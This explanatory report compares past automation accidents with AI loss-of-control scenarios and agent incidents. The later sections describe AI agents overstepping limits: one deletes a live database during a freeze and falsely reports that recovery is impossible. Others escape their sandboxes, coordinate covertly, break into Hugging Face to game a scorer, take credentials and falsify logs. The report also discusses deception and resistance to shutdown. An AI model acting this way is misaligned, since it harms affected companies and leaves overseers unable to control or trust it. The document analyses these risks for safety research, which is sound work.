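That imbalance matters for judging any automatic warning system. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate, about one in 20,000, though the true rate was somewhat different because not every flight passed a battery and some passed several. But real targets were so rare that the two errors made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American units. An AI classifier could do very well in a test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft and still fire on friendly aircraft in a similar share of its engagements in combat.

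*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. Their organisation taught them to react quickly and to trust the system "without question". Over 25 years the crews' role had changed from operating the system to supervising it, and nobody had worked out what a supervisor would need to know. Hawley calls the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's recommendations.

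Having a person in the loop is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. Petrov and the NORAD officers had a few minutes to consult a second source of information, but the Patriot crews had too little time and too little other information to make a useful check.

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, includes accidental exchanges of weapons among the catastrophes that AI-enabled command systems might cause. It judged that deep learning, the method behind current AI, had not yet significantly changed catastrophic risks in any field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, describes AI as already entering nuclear and military decision-making and warns that it may leave less time to respond. For systems close to nuclear weapons, it recommends independent review,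 audit logs and tests of how people work with the AI in practice.

The presidents of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not mention missile defence, but if it were extended to cover it, it would rule out the autonomous firing in Arnold and Toner's scenario. Even then, it would not prevent an AI from misreading a glare and passing the result to a president with only minutes to decide.

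### Programs that react to each other

In each of these false alarms, a machine misidentified what it detected or garbled a message. Automated systems can also cause an accident even when each one works as its owner intended.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A mutual fund company had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures, which are contracts whose price follows the share market. The program was set to sell 75,000 contracts, with a target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

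High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In a simplified model, the selling accelerates if each contract sold leads to more than about 11 trades in the next minute, because 9 per cent of 11 is roughly one. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours.

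A safeguard at the futures exchange stopped the fall at 2:45:28 p.m. by automatically halting trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some at a cent a share.

The regulators' account did not settle what caused the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and claimed that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. A crash that looked purely accidental for five years may therefore have involved some deliberate manipulation, although the feedback between the programs could have occurred without it.

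Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital had an accident that no market-wide pause interrupted. According to the SEC's order against the firm (2013), a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old, unused function, which a new type of order switched on. Knight's computers sent 97 warning emails before the market opened on 1 August 2012, but nobody acted on them. While handling 212 customer orders that day, the system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made matters worse. Knight lost over $460 million before it stopped the orders.

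The "flash war" argument applies this pattern to weapons. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, made it in his essay *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), which Arnold and Toner cite. Militaries want machines that decide faster than their opponents'. Each side keeps its software secret, so nobody can test how the two sides' systems behave together. If one system does something unexpected, the other responds at once, and the conflict may escalate before any commander understands it, with no outside authority able to stop it the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

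The Flash Crash is good evidence that programs working separately can together produce a spiral, and that people may be too slow to intervene. It is weaker evidence that such a spiral could lead to war. Aircraft and most missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, while a futures trade takes milliseconds, so commanders would often have some time to intervene unless they had given the machines permission to fire. The analogy fits cyber weapons better, since they can act about as fast as trading programs. However, a strike cannot be undone, whereas exchanges were able to cancel the worst trades of 2010 afterwards.

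### One flaw in many places

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers around the world an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and emergency call centres lost their systems. In a root cause analysis published that August, CrowdStrike reported that the update made its software look for a 21st input value when it had received only 20. The software then tried to read memory it should not have accessed, which crashed the whole computer.

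CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That stopped new crashes, but many computers already affected crashed each time they started and could not download the correction. Technicians had to fix many by hand, and it took about ten days for 99 per cent of the company's Windows installations to come back online. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, well above the billion-dollar thresholds in recent state laws. According to Microsoft, the crash affected less than one per cent of all Windows machines.

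Arnold and Toner's closest scenario involves self-driving taxis. The manufacturer teaches them to brake for human faces, tests the feature on a track, and sends it to the whole fleet. City buses are carrying a large advertisement with Bruce Springsteen's face, so the taxis brake whenever they come near a bus, causing thousands of collisions.

This is a common-mode failure, and as with two AI monitors that share a model, it cannot be detected from each system's failure rate alone. Suppose that 100 electricity companies each use an AI model that fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, one company has a failure about every ten days, and its neighbours can help. If all the companies use the same model and the same input makes it fail everywhere, all 100 fail at once about every three years.

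A bad version of a shared AI model could be easier to withdraw than CrowdStrike's faulty software was, but harder to notice. Many customers reach a model through its developer's servers, so the developer could withdraw the bad version in one place, without anyone visiting millions of machines. However, a flawed model may go on giving plausible answers, while a crashed computer is obviously broken. CrowdStrike found its error in little over an hour, whereas finding the error in the skin cancer scenario takes years.

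### Cascades through infrastructure

Failures can also spread between parts that are connected but otherwise unrelated. The standard example is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report (2004) traced the 2003 blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in its control room failed, and the operators did not know for more than an hour. Between 3:05 and 3:41 three high-voltage lines disconnected after touching trees that the company had not trimmed, and their load shifted to other lines. The regional coordinator might have noticed, but its diagnostic tool was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst forgot to switch its automatic mode back on after repairing it. Just before 4:06 another major line disconnected,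 and the failure began to spread faster than anyone could respond. By 4:13 it had stopped spreading, and more than 500 generating units had shut down.

The cascade ended without any operator stopping it, because the disturbance weakened with distance and automatic equipment had split the grid into separate areas, some of which could generate enough power to meet their own demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. The Task Force cited cost estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion, and Anderson and Bell (2012) attributed about 90 additional deaths in New York City to the blackout. The Task Force calculated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the blackout, in which the region lost 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much.

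A good AI monitor might have helped that afternoon, because for an hour an accurate picture of the grid would have let the operators prevent the blackout. But an AI controller could also do harm if operators trusted it too much, as FirstEnergy's operators did when they took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a windstorm damages the sensors at a chemical plant, and the control software keeps reporting that it is safe to leave the exhaust vents open. The plant's operators believe it because it has always been reliable, so they leave the vents open and a cloud of chlorine drifts towards the city.

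The 2003 blackout also provides a check on a scenario in which AI systems impose power cuts on America and Europe for three months. Stix and colleagues put the cost of that scenario at $2.26 trillion, at least 200 times the cost of the blackout. Much of the difference comes from the larger area and longer duration, but nothing in the 2003 case explains why the cuts would last three months. Engineers restored power in days because they could operate the grid themselves. For the cost to reach trillions, the scenario needs a reason why they could not simply switch the AI off, such as damaged equipment or a lack of staff who still know how to run the grid by hand.

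Newer guidance concentrates on keeping that ability. In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad published principles for using AI in infrastructure control systems, including human oversight and a safe way to fall back if the AI fails. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to plan for failures that prevention has missed. CNAS lists the loss of human skills among the dangers of putting AI into complex systems, along with the "lumberjack effect", in which better automation leads to worse consequences when it fails.

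### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow began *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however carefully people run them. These systems have two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that there is little slack, so a problem in one part spreads before anyone can contain it. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so cancelling a lecture does not close the library.

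Perrow also claimed that adding safeguards may not help, because each one adds complexity. The cases above give this claim some support. The false missile counts appeared in test messages that NORAD sent to make sure warnings would get through. The CrowdStrike software that crashed computers had been installed to protect them.

He also thought that no organisation could give people on the spot the freedom to improvise that complex systems need while imposing the strict central procedures that tightly coupled systems need.

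Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations do. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which ran dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check each other's work and encouraged staff to report mistakes. Who had authority also changed with the situation. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

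Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided more with Perrow. In his view, officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape because this spared them from examining how they had designed the system. Evidence for this comes from GAO (1985), which found that the warning system still used incompatible computers and lacked an uninterruptible power supply at its central command post.

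But there is also evidence that such accidents are not inevitable. GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, and NORAD responded by building a separate test site and changing the format of its messages. The only false alarms GAO thought could not be ruled out were those in which a sensor detects a real object, such as a falling rocket body, and misclassifies it. The Patriot shootdowns fit the reliability school even better, because the crews' training encouraged almost the opposite of what the Berkeley researchers had found on carriers.

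Neither theory makes a precise prediction, so it is hard to tell which is right. Perrow gives no accident rate, so his supporters can attribute any number of safe years to luck. Reliability theorists can explain any accident as a lapse by the organisation. In practice, the two groups agree on more than they dispute, since both would advise building slack into a system.

AI probably moves many systems towards the dangerous end of Perrow's scale. Arnold and Toner point out that engineers can test some older automation exhaustively, but that a modern AI model has too many possible inputs for this, and engineers often cannot explain why it acted as it did. This makes the model interactively complex even though it is a single component. High reliability may also be harder to achieve with AI because companies replace their models every few months, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew practises for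 years on equipment that hardly changes.

Reliable organisations also need honest reports of their mistakes. CNAS argues, partly for this reason, that AI catastrophes are especially likely to begin in China, where the government censors information about accidents. Censorship could plausibly have this effect, but companies and armed forces elsewhere also hide failures. In his memorandum on the 1980 alarms, the Secretary of Defense proposed to be "brutally honest internally" and to fix the system with as little publicity as possible.

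### How far the analogies go

Past accidents are good evidence that a failure mechanism is real. In 1979 test data reached a live warning system, and in 2010 well-behaved programs combined to cause a market crash. An assessor who finds the same arrangement around an AI system, such as a shared component or a control loop faster than any operator, has good reason to look for the same failure.

The costliest case discussed here caused losses of around $10 billion at most. Most of the cases were over in minutes or hours, although repairs took days. These figures are not an upper limit, because a false alarm that ends well costs almost nothing, however much damage it could have caused. But anyone proposing a scenario with losses hundreds of times larger should explain what would make it so much worse.

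We cannot estimate from these earlier accidents how often AI accidents will happen. Investigators study the accidents that attracted attention, and usually nobody counts the days without incident. Even the NORAD figures cover only one system with one set of procedures over 18 months. To forecast AI accidents from them, we would also need to know how many AI systems will control something dangerous, what permissions they will have and how often they will err, and the earlier cases don't include this information.

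A further gap is that none of the machines in these earlier accidents could learn which of its actions would lead people to switch it off, then avoid those actions while being watched. The nearest precedent is Boeing's 737 MAX. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor led its flight software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots pulled it up. The two crashes killed 346 people. Arnold and Toner describe a similar struggle in a scenario where an autopilot overrides its pilots, and add that an AI might learn to resist control during training. Boeing's software, by contrast, followed a fixed rule, and after the first crash engineers could work out what it would do next and how to disable it. The faulty chip at NORAD and the trading programs of 2010 could not learn to resist control either, and the five-second pause worked partly because no program could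 anticipate it.

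## Theoretical scenarios of losing control of AI agents

In the scenarios that most worry AI safety researchers, the AI's own behaviour makes it hard to stop, which was not the case in accidents with older automation. Nothing that severe has happened, so these scenarios rest on argument. They range from one agent misbehaving in an essential service to human extinction, and each depends on a chain of steps, some much less well supported than others. Chin complains that writing on extinction from AI is mostly vague and rarely explains, step by step, how present systems could come to threaten everyone.

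### An agent that exceeds its task

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns. A flaw in its objective causes it to send power to only one town during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the danger ends when the operators take back the controls. Carlsmith thinks the system would be much more dangerous if it resisted the operators or broke into other computers to improve its calculations.

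In one of the twelve scenarios whose costs Stix and colleagues estimated, a security AI locks out administrators. Hospitals and ports nearly stop operating. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

A catastrophic loss of control would require an operator to let an agent change a system that many people depend on. The agent would then have to act outside its task, because of a bad objective or an error, and the staff would have to be unable to reverse its actions before the failure spread. The early steps are plausible, since a coding agent has already wiped a company's database against instructions. The least plausible step is the agent resisting the staff's attempts to regain control. But a security agent might not need any drive to survive in order to resist, because its job is to lock out intruders. If it mistook the administrators for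 intruders, it would try to lock them out too.

Even so, somebody can usually disconnect the machines. How bad the accident gets then depends on whether the hospital or port can work without them.

### Why many goals would make survival and resources useful

The more severe scenarios require an AI that resists control for reasons of its own. The usual argument for expecting such resistance is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate goals are useful for very different final goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, building on work by Steve Omohundro, listed five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources.

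Carlsmith expects an AI system that pursues a flawed objective to seek power by default in ways its designers did not intend, but he limits this claim to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model represents fairly accurately what they could do with more or less power.

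One way to think about power is as the number of options an agent has. Suppose an agent could bring about any of ten outcomes, one of which is that people switch it off, and its goal ranks the ten at random. Being switched off would rank first in only one case in ten, so nine goals in ten would give the agent a reason to stay on. The weakness of this toy model is its assumption that goals are random. Developers train for some goals and against others, and they could try to train an agent to rank being switched off first whenever a person asks for it.

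Carlsmith's experimental example is a game of hide and seek. OpenAI trained two teams of simple AIs in a simulated world with blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used the ramps to get in. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to acquire resources without being directly rewarded for it. It provides little evidence on whether training could prevent such behaviour, since, as Carlsmith notes, nobody was trying to prevent it.

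One of several objections to the inference, made by the psychologist Steven Pinker among others, is that plenty of intelligent people show no interest in conquest. Carlsmith replies that this reflects their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI with much greater abilities might find many forms of power as easy to get as that cheque.

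AI agents may seek power because it is useful for reaching a goal, and this argument applies to a planner with any history. The objection that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, while AI has a different history, therefore does not answer it. A better version of the objection is that AI developers can select against every attempt to seize power that they observe, whereas evolution was not directed at producing creatures that avoid seizing power, and perhaps this selection is enough to prevent AI agents from doing so.

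An AI could have a bad objective and never consider seizing power. Carlsmith's grid AI might scheme to send all the electricity to one town without ever considering hacking. The researcher Ben Garfinkel suggested to him that people are somewhat similar, since most people rarely consider murder as a way of getting what they want. Carlsmith doubts that this comparison is reassuring, because murder hardly ever serves their goals anyway. He calls it "a delicate dance" for an AI to understand that power would help it and still consistently overlook that fact.

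He also says this argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. It is easy to call a system a "planner" in a weak sense, because it completes tasks in several steps, and then predict its behaviour as if it were a planner in a much stronger sense.

The argument establishes an incentive but cannot establish how strong it is or whether training will overcome it. Both depend on the task. A data centre is far more useful to an agent that a company tells to maximise profits for ten years than to one with an hour to book a flight.

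### Agents that keep running on outside computers

In the next scenario, an agent gets copies of itself running on computers that its developer does not control. It pays for the computers with money it earns or steals, and it makes further copies faster than people can remove them. Carlsmith describes a possible outcome in which there are so many copies that humans could destroy them all only by doing something as drastic as shutting down the internet. A group of agents could do the same by dividing up the work.

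*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND report, warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. It also finds no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Delay would therefore matter more than in the grid scenario, where the damage is obvious and stays in one place.

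The scenario assumes that the agent can obtain the model it runs on, find suitable hardware, maintain an income and stay hidden, and that it has a reason to do so. The proposed reason is instrumental convergence, though a badly worded instruction to keep a service running at all costs might also be enough. Stix and colleagues cite a dispute over whether an agent strictly has to copy itself to pose this kind of danger.

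In scenarios where an AI agent escapes human control by copying itself to other servers, the weakest step is surviving for months. Computer worms show that software can persist without intelligence. Conficker, which began to spread in 2008, was still infecting machines years later. But worms are small and can run on ordinary computers, whereas the most capable AI models need expensive chips in data centres, whose owners charge for use and monitor for misuse. Tests of separate skills, such as copying files or renting a server, cannot show whether an agent would survive against people determined to remove it.

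Control over an agent also depends on how people access the model. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off a misbehaving agent, at least until the agent obtains a copy of the model. If the developer has published the model, anyone can run it, and Somani and colleagues note that people can use and modify it with little oversight.

A population of such agents might do nothing more than pay its own computing bills, which would be a nuisance and a crime. But the agents would also be permanent, nobody could correct them, and they could switch to better models as these appeared.

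### AI research that outpaces its supervisors

Stix and colleagues list AI research as a high-stakes setting for AI, alongside critical infrastructure and the military. They worry that AI systems would speed up the development of better AI systems, which would then speed it up further. Grey and Segerie warn that such self-improvement could produce jumps in capability too fast for people to understand or control.

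Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose AI researchers take a year to double their own productivity. If each further doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, five doublings take about three years, and in theory infinitely many would fit into four. If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, five take more than eight years. Either outcome is possible even if AI does all the research. The need for chips and the wait for training runs to finish can slow progress however capable the researchers are.

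For speed to lead to a loss of control, people would also have to stop checking the agents' work. This might happen gradually, as the agents write more code and run more experiments than anyone can review, until supervisors rely on other AI systems to do the checking. Agents with a flawed objective might then pass it on to their successors, or the successors might acquire a new one that nobody notices. A pure malfunction could spread in the same way, through a faulty test that every later model learns to pass.

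The weakest step is the company's decision to continue the research. Supervisors who can no longer check the work could slow it down until they can check it again, unless they fear that a competitor won't slow down.

### From power-seeking to takeover

Carlsmith's argument for a takeover has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with the three properties he describes.
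2. Developers have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

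He was least sure of the third and fifth premises, giving each a 40 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are.

Carlsmith's third premise is that safe AI systems would be harder to build than unsafe ones that developers would still deploy. Difficulty in building safe systems might not lead to disaster if unsafe ones looked unsafe. Training often rewards a stand-in for what developers want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI that earned points for hitting blocks along a boat race course drove in circles hitting the same blocks. That flaw is obvious, but the premise requires flaws that testing does not reveal, or developers who deploy the system anyway. Testing could miss a flaw through deception, in which a system behaves well until people give it more power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition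 for such deception that some systems could distinguish training from use.

The harm in Carlsmith's fifth premise, permanent human disempowerment, is far greater than the $1 trillion of damage in his fourth. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, yet the pandemic didn't permanently disempower anyone. People would also react to the first trillion dollars of damage. He is still concerned because other misaligned systems might keep behaving well for a long time after deployment, then stop once earlier failures had weakened society enough to make seizing power worth the risk.

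Carlsmith admits that the overall scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that he mostly discusses it with people who already worry about it. But a catastrophe could happen even if not all six premises are true, for example if someone built such a system out of curiosity.

In the virus scenario from Bengio and colleagues (2025), a single act satisfies the fourth and fifth premises. It comes without warning, so nobody can react. But the AI has to get laboratory work done in secret, and an AI with the goal of surviving would have little reason to kill the people who run the power stations it depends on.

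*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fictional American company that automates its research and finds evidence that its newest model is misaligned. An oversight committee lets the work continue because a Chinese rival is close behind. Later models wait to attack until people have built them a robot economy, so the sudden takeover depends on people willingly handing over control for years beforehand. In an alternative ending, the committee slows the work down and people keep control.

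### The slow route

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow route to losing control that requires neither a shock nor an AI that seeks power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need human workers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A café's customers, for example, have money to spend mostly because they are paid to work.

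If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that do not. Wages shrink, so people have less power as consumers. A state that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens' goodwill. Rich AI companies can lobby against laws that would protect human jobs, which makes the economic harm harder to correct through politics. At best, people stay comfortable but no longer decide anything important. At worst, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

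The weakest step in the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) is that people who lose economic power will also lose political power. Political scientists have long argued that oil revenue makes governments less answerable to taxpayers, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Voters who still had power could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. The paper replies that AI would put pressure on every institution at once, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

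*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism seems stronger against Kasirzadeh's account, since a society that is falling apart may struggle to keep building data centres. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy may be booming, which could sustain AI progress and is also why nobody would raise an alarm.

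### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect society to eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control. Their forecast doesn't assume that AI seeks power. They expect AI to become more capable, and competition to push companies and governments into using it in riskier settings, with more affordances and permissions. People might create the state of vulnerability by their own choices, or an AI might create it by getting around its limits.

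Misalignment or a pure malfunction would then be enough to trigger a loss of control. They argue that even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could guarantee that an AI would never malfunction while in service, and every change to the system or its setting brings a new risk. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss of control forever, though they give no probability.

The dice comparison holds if the yearly risk is constant. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But if safeguards halved the yearly risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2 per cent. Disaster can therefore remain unlikely even if the yearly risk never reaches zero. This depends on how quickly the risk falls, and the argument includes no estimate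 of that rate.

The meaning of "catalyst" also shifts in the argument, from any malfunction to one that could start a disaster. Some malfunction is almost certain, but most are harmless. Stix and colleagues give the example of an early language model that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a very rare string of letters. Their conclusion follows only if society depends on AI so heavily that an ordinary fault could start a disaster, which is a much stronger claim than that AI will have broad permissions. At one point they also invoke the precautionary principle to assume that loss of control will happen. That may be a sensible way to plan, but it is not evidence that loss of control is likely.

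Finally, Stix and colleagues' definition of "loss of control" starts at $1.4 billion of damage. The CrowdStrike failure cost more than that without involving an AI agent, so it is easy to believe that an AI accident will eventually reach that size and be hard to contain. The argument gives much less support to extinction scenarios. Stix and colleagues think that layers of safeguards could prevent a loss of control indefinitely, so their conclusion is closer to a warning about neglecting these safeguards than a prediction.

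### The normal-technology objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI underlying most of these scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case in *AI as Normal Technology* rests largely on how technologies spread. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. In slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, and that a high test score does not show that a product is useful. On this view, organisations would adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and a system that took instructions too literally would fail at small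 jobs long before anyone trusted it with a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect accidents, and want governments to prepare by building resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover.

This is a strong objection to the takeover scenarios, because it makes them depend on people handing over power. But the history of automation only partly supports the objection. Uber's engineers disabled an emergency brake under commercial pressure, and the US Army trusted the Patriot system even though tests had shown that it misclassified aircraft.

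A second reply is that good behaviour in small jobs may not carry over to large ones. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use. If so, past reliability would be weaker evidence of future reliability for an AI than for a lift or a turbine.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against automated research. An AI company can use its own agents without waiting for hospitals or banks to buy them, so the research loop could run inside a few buildings while the rest of the economy changed slowly. To defend their view, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to argue that such research soon needs experience from the outside world, which may be true for some kinds of AI.

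The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the claim about speed itself, arguing that people already use AI for serious work without waiting for their institutions. *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a post on LessWrong, makes some of the same points with another year of evidence. It also suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if so, that has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

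The objection is hardest to sustain against a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as sensible, competitive organisations gradually adopt AI, without superintelligence or a sudden leap. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that institutions have decades to adapt, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will still have a reason to do so.

New model releases are weak evidence in this dispute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them supporters, since their thesis never depended on one release. By the same reasoning, an impressive release would not refute it. Better evidence would be how much authority organisations give to AI agents, how well they test the agents first, and whether they can still withdraw that authority.

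## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted a customer's data, broke into other companies' servers and bypassed protections on government websites, all without being instructed to. Reports of these incidents mention no deaths or injuries. But the incidents affected real systems and included several of the steps assumed in the loss-of-control scenarios.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had put the project under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. Stix and colleagues used this incident to compare definitions of loss of control.

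When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote in an apology that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this one had just been wrong about the recovery. A firmer explanation is that the agent, which was supposed to be developing software, could also change the database that the finished product used. Replit's chief executive said the company had begun automatically separating development from that database and was building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

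### The breach of Hugging Face

A year later, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two of its staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

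OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To pass a task, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to have internet access. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw the agent had to use could not be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

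The sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages, and agents found they could leave messages for each other there. On the evening of 8 July 2026, an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved.

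About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in the tests never used the board. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents established there when the attack began quickly joined in. A few agents coordinated the others. METR estimates that one of these coordinators sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active.

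### What the agents were trying to do

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already knew how to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had found each flag in the intended way. Early accounts instead described the breach as an attempt to steal test answers. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

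OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have submitted the flags days earlier, and breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

This case is evidence for part of the argument about instrumental convergence. The agents collected passwords, administrator rights and outside computing power because these were useful for passing a test. But OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions, so the behaviour may have been partly learned in training rather than worked out from the goal. The case gives little support to the idea that agents protect their own existence. METR describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, and sometimes crashed, to get information for other agents.

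The incident also involved deception. METR found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. In the cases it saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people, but the false records could also mislead an investigator who has to read them. All the falsified entries METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

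Some agents described the activity as unethical and left the board. Others noted that it was outside their task but joined anyway. One agent stopped because it was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

### Nine days to find the source

Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The company detected the intrusion and cut them off by 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. The company had already reported the case to law enforcement.

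OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, while OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July. By this time the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. The companies then realized they were investigating the same incident.

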